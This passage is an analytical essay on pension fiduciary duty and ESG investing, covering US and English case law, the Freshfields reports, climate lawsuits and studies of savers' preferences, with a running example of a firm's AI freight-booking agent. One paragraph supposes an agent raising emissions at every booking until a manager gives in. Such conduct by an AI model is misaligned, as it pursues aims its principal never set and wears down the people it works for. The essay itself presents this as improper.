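Justia's *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014) describes the main US authority, a case about a bank's retirement plan that let employees put their contributions into a fund holding mainly the bank's own stock. After the price fell, former employees sued, arguing that the plan's fiduciaries should have known the stock was overpriced and risky. The bank replied that the plan was partly meant to promote employee ownership, so the fiduciaries could keep the stock even if it was an imprudent way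 to save for retirement. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because the duty of prudence does not vary with a plan's "specific nonpecuniary goal", as quoted in NCEO's *What the Supreme Court's Dudenhoeffer Decision Means for ESOPs*.

Because the same passage limits "benefits" to financial ones, Schanzenbach and Sitkoff conclude that a pension trustee who acts for any other end breaks the duty of loyalty. The facts support them on one point, since employee ownership was supposed to be good for the employees, and so the Court was excluding even non-financial benefits to the beneficiaries themselves. The case is weaker authority on ties, because the bank wanted permission to take imprudent risks for a second goal, and the Court did not have to decide what a fiduciary may do when the second goal costs nothing. That left the Texas judge free to uphold the tiebreaker in 2025.

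The financial reading is openly paternalistic as policy. The government gives workers tax breaks to save, and the rule protects them in retirement from poor decisions they made when younger. It also spares trustees the task of combining the conflicting wishes of thousands of members. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff admit that this task is easier in a 401(k), where each worker picks from a menu of investments.

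### The slippery slope

Jack Lund, a senior policy adviser in the Labor Department's benefits office, made a blunter argument in a 2026 speech at an event of the OECD, a forum of mostly wealthy democracies. Morgan Lewis quotes Lund as warning that letting any purpose besides protecting workers "infect" pension decisions creates a slippery slope to a "divestment monstrosity". The remedy, on this view, is to forbid fiduciaries to consider anything except retirement benefits.

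The worry has some basis, because a rule that lets trustees pursue collateral benefits does not specify which ones. A trustee who may favour clean air may also favour local jobs or the union's coal mines. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff say that the law might as well let a trustee consider the preferences of the president or of the trustee's spouse. But private pensions in the United States have not gone far in this direction. Few 401(k) plans even offer an ESG fund, although trustees have been allowed to use collateral benefits as tiebreakers between investments for three decades.

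The department's enforcement policy now follows similar reasoning. In April 2026 the department told investigators to prioritize breaches of loyalty, including the pursuit of ESG objectives, and generally not to second-guess fiduciaries who had followed a careful process. Bloomberg Government's *Labor Benefits Chief Pledges Enforcement Focus on ESG in 401(k)s* (2026) reports that in May Daniel Aronowitz, who heads the benefits office, promised to act against "disloyal pursuits of ESG".

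### Who prevents the harm

If every delegate ignores harm to outsiders, someone else has to prevent it, and a defender of the strict view can reply that this is a job for legislatures, through taxes and regulation. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 for taxing activities that harm others, so that whoever causes the harm has a reason to reduce it. Delegates would then not need to consider outsiders themselves. With a tax of 190 dollars a tonne, the firm would pay 5,700 dollars more in tax on the dirtier freight option. An agent that considered only the firm's finances would therefore pay 300 dollars more for the cleaner option and save the firm 5,400 dollars overall. Any tax above 10 dollars a tonne would make the cleaner option cheaper for the firm.

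A tax has other advantages over conscientious delegates. It applies to every firm, so a firm that ships cleanly does not lose business to a rival that doesn't. Voters can remove legislators who set the tax badly, but they have no such control over the moral judgments of a pension trustee or an AI agent. A tax also sets one public price for a tonne of carbon dioxide, whereas each delegate would have to choose a price from widely differing estimates. Principals can still act themselves. Under the strict view, a retired worker may give part of her pension to a climate charity because the money is hers.

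This division of labour fails when the legislature does not act. The United States has no national carbon tax, and the White House has told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on emissions. In May 2026, according to Morgan Lewis, the securities regulator proposed rescinding a climate disclosure rule that had been on hold since 2024.

People not yet born are in the weakest position because they will bear much of the damage from today's emissions, while people who can vote now bear the cost of preventing it. Legislatures don't give unborn outsiders the protection that trust law gives unborn beneficiaries. A trustee owes duties to a grandchild who does not exist yet, and a living relative with a conflicting interest cannot sign away the grandchild's rights.

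Loyal delegates may also make regulation less likely. If a carbon tax would cost a firm more than a lobbying campaign to stop it, an agent that counts only the firm's interest has reason to recommend the campaign. The duty of loyalty includes no rule about political activity, so anyone who relies on legislation to prevent harm needs a separate one.

A defender of this view can still argue that trustees do not gain the legislature's powers just because no law addresses a harm. Legislators may have considered a tax and rejected it, and a trustee who imposes the cost anyway is using other people's savings to overrule them. This is a strong argument about authority, but it does not show that the harm is acceptable, and it is least persuasive when the victims had no vote.

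### Ties

The strict view is hardest to defend when helping outsiders costs the beneficiaries nothing. If two investments are financially equal, forbidding a trustee to choose the cleaner one because it is cleaner does not protect the beneficiaries. Even Megarry thought that criticism of a trustee who made that choice would be "difficult to sustain in practice", whatever the position in theory. A trust-law commentary on JD Supra considers two equally suitable companies, only one of which meets ESG standards, and leaves open whether a trustee may legally choose that one for that reason.

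Schanzenbach and Sitkoff reply that a pair of identical investments is a "unicorn". If two companies offer the same expected return and risk, a trustee should normally buy both, because holding both is less risky than holding either alone. If the trustee can buy only one, the claim that the two are equal depends on forecasts that are open to dispute.

Small errors in those forecasts can be expensive. A committee could hardly tell in advance that one fund would earn 5.8 percent a year and another 6 percent, yet the difference on 100 million dollars over twenty years is about 12 million. Such errors would tend to cancel out if committees settled ties at random, but not if a committee declared a tie whenever the fund it favoured was slightly behind.

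This argument is convincing for share funds but less so for purchases with known terms. A freight agent cannot send the same crate by two routes, and anyone can check whether two quotes have the same price and delivery date. The agent must still judge each carrier's reliability, but that leaves less room to disguise a preference than a twenty-year forecast does. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff would refuse the tiebreaker even to a trustee who could make only one of two equal investments, because allowing the defence invites false claims of a tie.

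### The freight choice on this view

Under the strict view, the firm's AI agent books option A because it is 300 dollars cheaper and the firm has given no instruction about emissions. The agent does not weigh the 5,700 dollars of harm to others. If it has no authority to give 300 dollars of the firm's money to a climate charity, it also has no authority to spend that money on cleaner freight for the same purpose. However, the argument against ESG investing that selling oil shares may change nothing does not apply here. Option B would avoid 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the agent passes up a real benefit to outsiders by booking option A.

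A tax or a limit on emissions could change the choice, and so could the firm's own costs. If option A carried a 10 percent chance of losing a customer worth 5,000 dollars in profit, the expected loss would be 500 dollars, and the agent should pay 300 dollars to avoid it. The agent would need evidence for the 10 percent and could not inflate it to justify the cleaner option.

The firm's instructions could also change the choice. A standing policy of paying up to 20 dollars for each tonne avoided would allow option B, which costs 10 dollars a tonne. Pension law does not let savers relax the rule in this way, partly to protect them from choices they make when young and partly because they may disagree with one another. Neither reason applies to a firm that ships goods, so the strict rule suits it better as a default that it can override.

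The agent may also report how the options differ. Telling the firm that option B costs 300 dollars more and emits 30 tonnes less takes little of the firm's time and leaves the decision with the firm. Even on the strictest reading, this serves the firm, which cannot authorise the cleaner option without knowing about it. But the report has to be accurate and proportionate. An agent that raised emissions at every booking until a manager gave in would be pursuing an aim the firm never set. If the agent makes thousands of bookings a week, it would do better to ask once for a standing rule.

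## The view that long-term risks to the beneficiary must be weighed

Some lawyers agree that fiduciaries should consider only the beneficiary's financial interests, but argue that doing so requires studying environmental risks. If a pension plan expects to own a coastal property company for thirty years, rising seas could reduce what its members eventually receive. A trustee who never checks the flood risk has ignored a financial risk, much like one who never checks the company's debts.

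The argument rests on the duty of prudence, which requires a trustee to gather the facts that a competent professional would expect to affect an investment. Pension plans invest over decades, and some environmental facts will affect returns in that time. A trustee who refuses to consider those facts therefore breaches the duty, however good their motives. The Labor Department came close to this position in climate wording it proposed in 2021 and later softened.

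Schanzenbach and Sitkoff deny that the law requires ESG investing. A prudent trustee may buy a fund that tracks the whole market without studying any company's flood risk or debts. Share prices may also already reflect flood risk. This is a good objection to a general duty to pick shares by ESG factors. It is weaker when a trustee has put much of the plan's money into companies exposed to flooding, because taking too much of one risk is imprudent even when the market has priced it correctly.

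### The Freshfields reports

The law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer gave the argument its best-known form in UNEP FI's *A legal framework for the integration of environmental, social and governance issues* (2005). UNEP FI is a partnership between the United Nations Environment Programme and financial firms. Thirteen of its asset managers and pension funds, which together managed $1.7 trillion, asked whether the law permitted, required or hampered the use of ESG factors. The lawyers examined the law in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan.

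They concluded that using ESG factors to predict financial performance more reliably "is clearly permissible and is arguably required" in all nine. A flow chart separates what a fiduciary must consider from what a fiduciary may consider:

- An ESG factor must enter the analysis if the fiduciary reasonably expects it to have a material effect on the investment's financial performance.
- It must also enter if the fiduciary reasonably believes that the beneficiaries clearly agree about it.
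- It may enter if it distinguishes investments that are otherwise equally attractive.

The requirement applies only to the decision process. Freshfields let fiduciaries decide how much weight to give each factor. A fiduciary could study a company's flood risk, decide that it was too small to matter and buy the shares. Courts would judge the decision on what the fiduciary knew at the time.

Elsewhere in the report, the lawyers dropped the word "arguably" and wrote that fiduciaries must have regard to ESG factors "at some level" in every decision. Their evidence was that such factors often affect value. That supports a duty to check where a risk is plausible, but it hardly shows that a trustee buying three-month government debt needs to consider environmental factors.

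In the foreword, two of the clients said they hoped the findings would dispel the belief that fiduciaries may only maximise returns. Freshfields did the work without charge. The firm had successfully represented the coal board's trustees in *Cowan v Scargill*, the leading case for the opposing view. It argued that lawyers had misread the decision, which established only that trustees must use their powers for the purpose of the trust.

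UNEP FI's *Fiduciary responsibility* (2009), a sequel to the 2005 report on putting its advice into practice, called the earlier report "arguably the single most effective document" for promoting ESG integration. UNEP FI was judging its own publication, but fund managers and campaigners later cited the 2005 report widely.

Freshfields returned to the subject in 2021 with *A Legal Framework for Impact*, which covered eleven jurisdictions. According to UNEP's *Major international legal report backs growing institutional investor focus* (2021), UNEP FI commissioned it with the Generation Foundation and the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investors' network. The 2005 report was about how the environment affects investments, while the new one was about whether investors should try to change the environment, for example by pressing companies to cut emissions.

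Under the 2021 report, whether an investor must consider reducing a harm depends on the investor's reason for doing so. If reducing the harm would help the investor meet its financial goals, the investor must generally consider trying, and then act on what it concludes. If the investor wants to reduce the harm for its own sake, the law generally permits this but does not require it, and only in some circumstances, such as where the fund's purpose allows it. The report therefore extended the duty from studying a risk to considering how to reduce it, but the duty still came from the beneficiary's financial interest.

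### Three lawsuits

Law firms' opinions do not bind courts, and savers have brought three cases to try to turn this argument into an enforceable duty. Mark McVeigh, a 23-year-old Australian who could not draw on his pension savings until 2055, sued the Retail Employees Superannuation Trust (REST) in 2018. He claimed that the trustee had told him too little about how it handled climate risk and had failed to manage that risk with proper care.

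The two sides settled on 2 November 2020, shortly before the trial. REST, which managed about A$57 billion, accepted that climate change is "a material, direct and current financial risk to the superannuation fund". It agreed to aim for a portfolio with net zero emissions by 2050, test its strategy against different climate scenarios and publish its holdings. No judge decided whether REST had broken the law, so the case set no legal precedent, though other funds could take the settlement as a warning.

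In October 2025, four young people sued the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, which invests the national pension savings of 22 million people. They allege that the board underestimates climate risk while investing billions of dollars in oil, gas and coal. They are seeking a declaration that the board has breached its duties, not money. *Legal Challenge to Protect CPP from Climate Risk*, published by Shift, a campaign group that supports the case, lists when each of them can first draw a pension, from 2058 for a self-employed farmer to 2069 for a conservation worker.

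The board had dropped its target of net zero emissions by 2050 earlier that year. According to Benefits Canada, Michel Leduc, a senior executive at the board, responded that the new wording had not changed the fund's focus on climate change. He described climate as one of many risks the fund must manage as it seeks the best long-term return without undue risk.

At a hearing in Toronto on 12 November 2026, the board asked the judge to dismiss the case on the more basic ground that it owes contributors no fiduciary duty (Shift, *Protect our pensions*, 2026). Brezden (2026), in *CPP Investments Claims No Direct Fiduciary Duty*, reports a narrower claim, that the board owes no "direct" duty. The word "direct" matters because the board's founding statute tells it to manage the money in the best interests of contributors and beneficiaries, and a public body can have such an instruction without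 individual savers having the right to enforce it. If the board wins on this point, the judge may never consider climate risk. The court had not ruled by late November.

The American case concerns a single fund on a 401(k) menu. Renee Kvek, a former employee of the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, filed *Kvek v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2026) in a federal court in Seattle on 3 March. Clark (2026) reports in *Lawsuit targets 401k managers for ignoring climate threats* that the plan has about 1.7 billion dollars and 23,448 participants, and that the case is the first to claim that ignoring climate risk violates ERISA.

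Kvek objects to the Westwood Quality SmallCap Fund, which invests in smaller companies. According to the complaint, the fund's managers say they neither model nor manage climate risk, and the fund has more than twice its benchmark's exposure to the industries most vulnerable to that risk. Kvek also alleges high fees, poor returns and a conflict of interest at Fidelity, which served the plan as both trustee and adviser. She wants the firm to restore the plan's losses and the court to order better management.

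Cushman & Wakefield sells advice on climate risk and tells its clients that "[c]limate risk is financial risk". This may be Kvek's most useful evidence, because the law expects more of fiduciaries with special skills. The firm will find it awkward to argue that it could not be expected to measure flood and fire risk for its own workers, as it does for clients.

Harm is harder for the plaintiff to show. Bloomberg Law's *Cushman & Wakefield Decries Novel 401(k) Climate Risk Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company moved to dismiss the suit in May, arguing that nothing indicated its employees had suffered from the alleged climate risks of one investment option. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Cushman & Wakefield Suit Over 401(k) Climate Risks Draws Doubts* (2026) thought the suit was unlikely to prompt many similar ones. Ropes & Gray's *Climate Risk Meets ERISA* contends that the climate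 theory arguably rests on a false premise, and that the suit really depends on its ordinary complaints about fees and performance. Those complaints need a meaningful benchmark, which is a comparable fund that did better.

High fees have already cost Kvek money, but a climate loss may still be years away. Anyone who sues over a slow risk before it causes a loss will have no loss to show, but by the time the loss occurs, it will be too late to prevent. A court order to change the process would help more than damages would.

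A Washington judge has since sent the case to a federal court in Illinois, according to Law360's *Cushman & Wakefield 401(k) Climate Risk Suit Shipped To Ill*, and no reported decision yet addresses the merits. Morgan Lewis contrasts the case with an earlier ERISA suit that attacked the use of ESG strategies. Plan committees now face claims both for using ESG strategies and for neglecting climate risk, though the Labor Department is unlikely to bring a claim like Kvek's because its focus is on disloyalty.

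### A worker aged 25 and a pensioner aged 80

The plaintiffs in the Canadian case also invoke the duty of impartiality, which requires a trustee to consider beneficiaries fairly when their interests differ. CCLI's *Canada Pension Plan Investment Board sued by beneficiaries* (2026) lists it with prudence and loyalty among the duties allegedly breached. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Canadian pension fund sued over alleged climate risk management* calls the suit the first anywhere to focus on impartiality across generations.

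The duty is old. In *Cowan v Scargill*, Megarry described trustees as "holding the scales impartially between different classes of beneficiaries". The US Supreme Court relied on the same tradition in *Varity Corp. v. Howe* (1996), an ERISA case, when it noted the need "to preserve assets to satisfy future, as well as present, claims".

The interests of a 25-year-old worker and an 80-year-old pensioner in the same fund can conflict. Suppose the fund can buy either a coal business that will return 8 percent a year for 15 years and 2 percent a year after that, or a grid company that will return 6 percent a year throughout. After 15 years, 10,000 dollars invested in the coal business has grown to about 31,700 dollars, compared with 24,000 in the grid company. The grid investment overtakes the coal investment after about 22 years, when the worker is 47 and the pensioner would be 102. After 40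 years, when the worker is 65, the coal investment is worth 52,000 dollars and the grid investment 102,900.

Holding the coal business for 15 years and then switching, as a sceptic would advise, works only if the fund sells before other investors notice the coming decline, since the price will fall once they do. It also fails when a risk threatens most of the economy at once, because there is nowhere safe to move the money. The conflict between old and young members is therefore sharpest for risks that are slow, widespread and hard to price, such as climate change.

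Impartiality does not require equal results. A trustee can weigh both members' interests and still choose the coal business, perhaps because the fund needs cash to pay pensions this year. Courts are reluctant to overturn such a judgment. But the trustee cannot leave the young worker's interests out of the calculation. The duty matters less in a 401(k), where the worker and the pensioner have separate accounts and can choose different funds.

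Weighing long-term risks to beneficiaries is the closest pension law comes to a duty across generations. A member aged 25 today may still be drawing a pension in the 2090s. The 2005 Freshfields report also cites guidance from Britain's pensions regulator that a scheme's beneficiaries may include members' dependent children and prospective members, who could join later if they qualify. A trustee may therefore have some duty to people who have not yet started work, and possibly to people not yet born.

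But the trustee owes this duty to future people only as beneficiaries of the fund. A child born in 2060 who never joins the scheme or depends on a member has no claim on the trustee, even if companies in the portfolio cause the child's home to flood. The 25-year-old worker has a claim only about the pension. The Canadian applicants challenge this limit by arguing that their best interests include a "livable climate" as well as a healthy economy. Under ERISA, that argument would be very difficult to make because the Supreme Court has read "benefits" to mean financial benefits.

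Discounting reduces the weight of long-term losses even when they fall on a fund's own members. If a fund expects to earn 6 percent a year, preventing a loss of 1 million dollars in 40 years is worth about 97,000 dollars to it today. If the loss is 100 years away, preventing it is worth about 3,000 dollars. At a constant 2 percent, the near-term rate in the EPA's central estimate of climate damage, preventing the same loss in 100 years would be worth about 138,000 dollars. A fiduciary has good reason to use the fund's own expected return, since the money could otherwise grow at that rate, but a careful trustee who does so will spend very little to prevent losses a century away.

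### Do ESG factors affect returns?

The duty to study a risk depends on evidence that the risk matters. *ESG and Financial Performance* (Friede, Busch and Bassen, 2015) combined earlier reviews covering about 2,200 studies. Roughly 90 percent of the studies found that companies with better ESG records did at least as well financially as others, and most found that they did better.

Most of that evidence concerns companies' results, not investors' returns. Among the studies of actual portfolios, only about 15 percent found a positive effect and 11 percent found a negative one, and the rest were neutral or mixed. Counting studies also does not show how large an effect is, and journals may prefer to publish positive findings. Friede worked for Deutsche Bank's asset management business, which sells ESG funds. *Does Sustainability Generate Better Financial Performance?* (Atz et al., 2023), a later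 review of 1,141 papers from 2015 to 2020, found that ESG investing had on average performed about the same as conventional investing.

In theory, green assets should eventually earn less than other assets. In *Sustainable Investing in Equilibrium* (2021), Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor model a market in which some investors enjoy owning green companies. Those investors pay more for the shares and accept a lower return. Green shares may also hold their value better if the climate turns out worse than expected, and investors will pay for that protection too.

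The model also explains how green shares can do very well for a while. If investors demand a 5 percent return, a green company's share that pays 5 dollars a year forever is worth 100 dollars. If they come to like green companies and settle for 4 percent, the price rises to 125 dollars. Existing owners gain 25 percent, but later buyers earn 4 percent a year, so the past gain is a sign of lower returns to come.

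Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor tested this in *Dissecting Green Returns* (2022). They sorted US shares by environmental rating and found that the greenest third beat the least green third by a cumulative 174 percentage points between November 2012 and December 2020. Using a measure of climate coverage in newspapers, they estimated that almost none of the gap would have appeared without unexpected increases in public concern about the climate. The estimate depends on how well newspaper coverage tracks investors' worries, but it is a serious reason not to assume that green shares will keep outperforming as they did in that period.

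Recent fund figures add little evidence. Almazora cites a Morgan Stanley analysis that put sustainable funds 0.9 percentage points ahead in the first half of 2026, but Morgan Stanley sells sustainable investments. The two groups of funds may also hold different mixes of countries and industries, so the gap may have nothing to do with sustainability. The same series showed sustainable funds behind in the second half of 2024 and well ahead in the first half of 2025.

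Six months of data is weak evidence of a lasting advantage. As a rough calculation, if chance alone typically moves the gap between the two groups by 5 percentage points a year, it typically moves the gap by about 3.5 points over half a year, nearly four times the 0.9-point lead. On the same assumption, an analyst would need about 100 years of data to confirm a true advantage of 1 point a year by the usual statistical standard.

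This evidence is too weak to show either that a trustee must buy green funds or that doing so is imprudent. Trustees still have a duty to look for long-term risks, because that duty requires only a plausible risk to the particular investment. A flood can ruin a coastal property company whether or not ESG funds as a group beat the market. Lower returns on green shares do not by themselves make buying them imprudent, since a young worker exposed to decades of climate risk might sensibly accept those returns as the price of insurance.

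### The freight choice over a longer period

Under this view, the firm's AI agent still considers only the firm's interests, but it must include costs that the dirtier option may later bring to the firm, such as a carbon charge, an unreliable supply or a customer who objects. Option B costs 10 dollars for each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoids. If the agent estimates a 25 percent chance that the firm will have to pay more than 40 dollars a tonne on this shipment, option B is better on financial grounds alone.

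The agent must count only the costs that today's choice affects. A carbon charge that begins in 2031 will not apply to a crate that ships this week. The European Union already charges large ships for emissions on voyages to and from its ports, but a carrier's quote may include that charge, in which case the agent should not add it again.

The calculation is different for longer commitments. Suppose the firm sends one such shipment a week and wants a ten-year contract. Option B would cost an extra 15,600 dollars a year, or 156,000 over the contract, and would avoid 1,560 tonnes a year. If the agent expects a 50 percent chance of a charge of 60 dollars per tonne in each of the last six years, the expected cost of staying with option A is 280,800 dollars. Discounted at 8 percent a year, the extra cost of option B is about 105,000 dollars and the expected cost of staying with option A is about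 159,000, so option B is still cheaper. The agent should also ask for a contract on option A that the firm can leave if the charge is introduced, which might be cheaper than either ten-year commitment.

All of this depends on the firm's actual time horizon. The ten-year figures should matter to a family firm that expects to ship goods for decades, but not to one that will close next spring. An agent that works from a monthly freight budget could easily miss the difference, much as a fund manager judged on quarterly returns may neglect a member who retires in 2066. If nobody has told the agent how long the firm expects to need the route, it should ask before it signs.

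No matter how far ahead the agent looks, it counts only the effects on the firm. The dirtier shipment does 5,700 dollars of harm. If that harm fell on everyone in proportion to economic output, a firm that produced a millionth of the world's output would bear about half a cent of it, and the agent would ignore the rest.

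## The view that the beneficiary's own values may be weighed

The two views described so far treat a beneficiary's interests as purely financial. On a third view, a loyal delegate may also act on the beneficiary's values, because they are part of what the beneficiary wants. A retired teacher, for example, may be willing to give up a few dollars of pension a month for clean rivers. Harm to outsiders counts, on this view, to the extent that the beneficiary cares about it.

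### Welfare and market value

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Hart and Zingales (2017) accept Milton Friedman's 1970 claim that executives should run a company according to its owners' desires, but dispute his claim that those desires "will generally be to make as much money as possible". They note that people pay extra for electric cars and free-range chicken, and ask why someone who would spend 100 dollars to prevent 120 dollars of pollution would not want a company they partly own to do the same.

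Friedman argued that companies should make money and let shareholders do good with their share of it. Hart and Zingales agree about charity, because a gift does as much good coming from a shareholder as from the company. They disagree when harm is part of how the company makes its money. If Walmart sells high-capacity gun magazines, its shareholders could spend the profits on gun control, but it might be more efficient not to sell the magazines. Their argument therefore applies only when the company can avoid the harm more cheaply than its shareholders could undo it with their own money.

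They express this in a simple model. Each shareholder gives harm to outsiders a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means treating a dollar of harm like a dollar of lost profit. A shareholder votes for the clean option when

weight × harm avoided > profit given up.

Suppose a company can earn 150 dollars and cause 60 dollars of pollution, or earn 100 dollars and cause none. The clean option gives up 50 dollars to avoid 60 dollars of harm, so only shareholders who put a weight above 50/60 on harm to others vote for it. If the harm avoided were also 50 dollars, nobody would. Corporate charity is like this second case in the model, and there the model's conclusion matches Friedman's.

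The size of a shareholding makes no difference to how its owner votes, because of the model's assumption that people feel responsible only for a matching share of the harm. Someone who owns a thousandth of the company gives up a thousandth of the profit and feels responsible for a thousandth of the pollution. Without this assumption, small shareholders would vote for the clean option almost regardless of its cost to the company, since they would pay so little of it themselves.

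Hart and Zingales propose that directors and fund managers poll their investors or put the main choices to a vote. For compulsory retirement plans, where savers cannot leave, they think a vote of the whole fund is the only workable method. They are writing mainly about what managers should do, and US pension law is a serious obstacle to their proposal because ERISA protects only financial benefits. The Labor Department now proposes to remove even the 2022 provision on workers' preferences.

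### The English tests

English law gives pension trustees more room. The Law Commission's *Fiduciary duties of investment intermediaries* summarises its 2014 report, which concluded that financial return should be trustees' main concern but that the law is flexible enough to allow "other, subordinate, concerns". Trustees may act on a non-financial concern if it passes two tests, which a note on Mondaq sets out:

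1. The trustees have good reason to think that members would share the concern.
2. The decision does not risk significant financial detriment to the fund.

Suppose the trustees of a hospital workers' pension fund want to sell its tobacco shares because smoking kills people. They first need grounds for believing that the members object to tobacco, such as a survey, and then advice on how the sale would affect the fund. The trustees may sell if tobacco is 1 percent of the portfolio and the adviser expects little effect, but not if the sale would seriously damage the fund, even when the members object just as strongly.

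The second test is looser than the American tiebreaker, because English trustees may accept a small expected loss. The Commission did not specify how large a loss is "significant", and Mondaq notes that its guidance gives no single way to establish what members think. According to the report, trustees don't need unanimity. It may be enough that most members oppose an investment and the rest are neutral, but if members are split on a controversial issue, trustees should keep to financial factors. Trustees may sometimes assume that members agree without asking them, for example about a company that makes cluster bombs in breach of international conventions.

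The IFoA, the British actuaries' professional body, has told the Law Commission that the test does not seem workable and that the line between financial and non-financial factors has confused trustees.

The other main authority, *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022), concerned two charities whose purposes included protecting the environment and relieving poverty. Their trustees wanted to exclude investments that conflicted with the Paris climate agreement, even though this might reduce returns. Somers-Joce and Koch (2022) explain that the High Court began with why trustees have the power to invest, which is to further the charity's purposes. They normally do this by seeking the best financial return. But trustees who reasonably think an investment conflicts with those purposes may exclude it, after weighing how serious the conflict is against the risk of financial loss. If they do this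 properly, the judge said, nobody can criticise them in law "even if the court or other trustees might have come to a different conclusion".

*Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees*, a journal note on the case, says the decision gives charity trustees broader discretion than lawyers had understood. The decision helps pension trustees less, because a pension fund exists to pay pensions. The judge also warned charity trustees to be careful about deciding on purely moral grounds, since a charity's supporters and beneficiaries may legitimately disagree. The case is therefore better authority for following a trust's purpose than for following the values of its supporters or beneficiaries.

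### Attempts to clarify the law in 2025 and 2026

Campaigners have tried to write into legislation that trustees may consider members' views. The Impact Investing Institute's *Proposed draft changes to the Occupational Pension Schemes (Investment) Regulations 2005* (2025) offered wording that would allow trustees to do so without requiring it. Mayer Brown's *Issues Affecting All Schemes* (2026) describes an amendment to the Pension Schemes Bill that would have let trustees take members' views into account when judging the members' best interests. The government declined to support the amendment and promised guidance instead.

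On 23 March 2026 the House of Lords then voted down the government's own plan, an amendment that would have required ministers to issue guidance on trustees' investment duties, as Burges Salmon's *A Step Back?* (2026) reports. In the debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Pension Schemes Bill* (2026), the former judge Lord Thomas supported the amendment. He said that opponents had misunderstood it, because guidance could only explain the law and a court could overrule any that tried to change it. He also called the Law Commission's paper "not entirely clear". The *Pension Schemes Act 2026* has no section on such guidance.

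The government published draft guidance on 5 November 2026, apparently without special statutory force. Conway's *Govt launches trustee fiduciary duty guidance consultation* reports that trustees could consider risks to the whole economy, and effects on members' future living costs where there is "a credible financial connection". This would widen what counts as financial, but it would not help a member who objects to tobacco on principle. LexisNexis' *DWP sets out scope of forthcoming fiduciary duty guidance for pension trustees* had earlier reported that the guidance would also explore how trustees may take account of members' views. Even if the final version does, it will not replace the 2014 test. Torsten Bell, the pensions minister, said on 23 November that the guidance creates no new legal duties, according to UK Parliament's *Pension Funds* (2026).

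### What savers want

A Dutch pension fund for retail workers gave members a real vote on whether it should press companies harder on some of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Bauer, Ruof and Smeets (2021), in *Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments*, surveyed 1,669 members and found about two-thirds in favour, including many who expected this pressure to reduce returns. The fund adopted the policy, and support was still strong in a second survey of 3,186 members.

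Because the vote was real, this is better evidence than an ordinary poll, in which people can claim to be generous at no cost. But one vote among thousands is unlikely to decide the outcome, so a member can still support a good cause without expecting to pay for it. Hart and Zingales assume that people vote as if their own vote were decisive, which may be too optimistic.

*Impact Investing* (2021), by Barber, Morse and Yasuda, compares ordinary venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, with "impact" funds that also pursue a social or environmental goal. The impact funds earned 4.7 percentage points a year less. Part of that gap could be bad luck, so the researchers also used investors' choices to estimate how much return they had knowingly given up, and put it at 2.5 to 3.7 points. This is a large sacrifice, since a million dollars grows to about 3.1 million in ten years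 at 12 percent a year, but only to about 2.4 million at 9 percent.

However, most of these investors were institutions, such as foundations, banks and public pension funds. When a public pension fund accepts a lower return, its managers make that choice with its members' money. In the study, investors under political pressure gave up more return, and those under legal restrictions such as ERISA gave up less. The study is therefore good evidence that delegates will accept lower returns for social benefits, but it only weakly supports the claim that savers want them to.

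Some fund managers now let savers choose how their share of a fund's votes is cast. About 40,000 investors took part in a 2024 pilot by Vanguard, one of the largest US fund managers, and roughly a quarter of them chose a policy that favours ESG proposals. Most of the others chose to follow each company's board or Vanguard's own policy. Only a small fraction of eligible investors took part, and they probably cared more than average about how their votes were cast. Even so, support for ESG was well below the two-thirds support among the Dutch members. The Dutch members answered yes or no to one proposal, while Vanguard's investors picked from a menu, and the label "ESG" is more divisive in the United States. A manager who applied the Dutch result to American savers would probably misjudge them.

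### Why low uptake is hard to read

Only about 5 percent of 401(k) plans offered an ESG fund in 2025, and such funds held under 1 percent of plan assets on average. If savers cared as much as the Dutch vote suggests, one might expect more of them to own these funds.

But most workers had no ESG fund to choose. If the average counts plans without one as zero, plans that do offer one could hold almost 20 percent of their assets in it (1 percent divided by 5 percent). They probably hold much less, but we can't tell from the published average. Many workers also stay in the default fund the committee selects, perhaps more from inattention than from indifference to pollution.

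Hart and Zingales offer another reason with a model in which people willingly pay full price for shares in a polluting company, because they do not feel responsible for decisions they had no part in. The same people may vote for the company to stop polluting. Hart and Zingales also point out that the special-purpose funds of the time mostly avoided controversial shares instead of buying them and pressing for change. A saver could sensibly think that selling oil shares achieves nothing and still want the fund to vote for lower emissions. In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales (2022) add that shareholders have increasingly pressed companies on environmental and social issues, sometimes at a cost to market value.

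So low uptake is a reason for caution about the Dutch result, but it does not disprove it. Trustees who claim their members care deeply about the climate should ask them before spending the members' money.

### When beneficiaries disagree

A survey can mislead even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose 10 percent of a fund's members reply, and two-thirds of them want a greener policy. If only 45 percent of the rest agree, support across the fund is about 47 percent, and trustees who rely on the survey will mistake a minority for a majority. The wording can also bias the result. "Should your pension help to protect the planet?" will get more support than "Would you accept a smaller pension to reduce emissions?", and trustees who already favour one policy may write the question that suits them.

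Better methods can reduce these errors. Trustees can survey a random sample, follow up with people who don't reply, state the expected cost and have someone independent write the questions. But even if the survey is accurate, members may disagree. Suppose 6,000 of a fund's 10,000 members vote for a policy that costs each member 20 dollars a year. The 4,000 who voted against it will together pay 80,000 dollars a year for other people's values. A majority vote also doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so 6,000 members with a mild preference can outvote 4,000 who badly need the money.

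Defenders of the view can reply that the English test limits how much the minority can lose, because trustees may not risk significant financial detriment. They can add that savers with individual accounts can each pick a fund that suits them and pay for it alone. A purely financial policy also imposes on a minority, since members who detest tobacco must own shares in tobacco companies. Friedman could respond that those members can give their gains to a cancer charity, but that only works if the gift can undo the harm for no more than it would have cost the company to avoid it.

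The third reply does not make the two sides equal. A member who loses 20 dollars a year from a pension has lost something the trustees had a duty to protect, while a member who dislikes the fund's holdings still receives the full pension. This is a good reason to require broad agreement and a low cost, as the Law Commission did. Hart and Zingales concede that if shareholders' social preferences differ enough, maximising market value may be the best available goal.

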